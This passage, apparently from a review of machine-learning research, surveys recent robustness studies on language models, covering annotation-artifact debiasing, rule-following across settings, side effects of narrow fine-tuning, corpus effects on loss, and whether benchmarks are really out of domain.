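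Recent papers show that robustness research has changed more than it has shrunk. Some continue the older work, such as a 2026 study that uses a product-of-experts method to reduce the effect of annotation artifacts in language inference. Others study shifts that researchers rarely considered when every model had one task. Hou and colleagues tested in 2026 whether a model trained under one set of rules can follow another, and Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues studied how narrow fine-tuning changes answers on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared how different corpora affect a language model's losses.

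Spiesberger and colleagues questioned whether common benchmarks are out of domain at all. Outside researchers can't check this for most commercial models because they can't see the training data.
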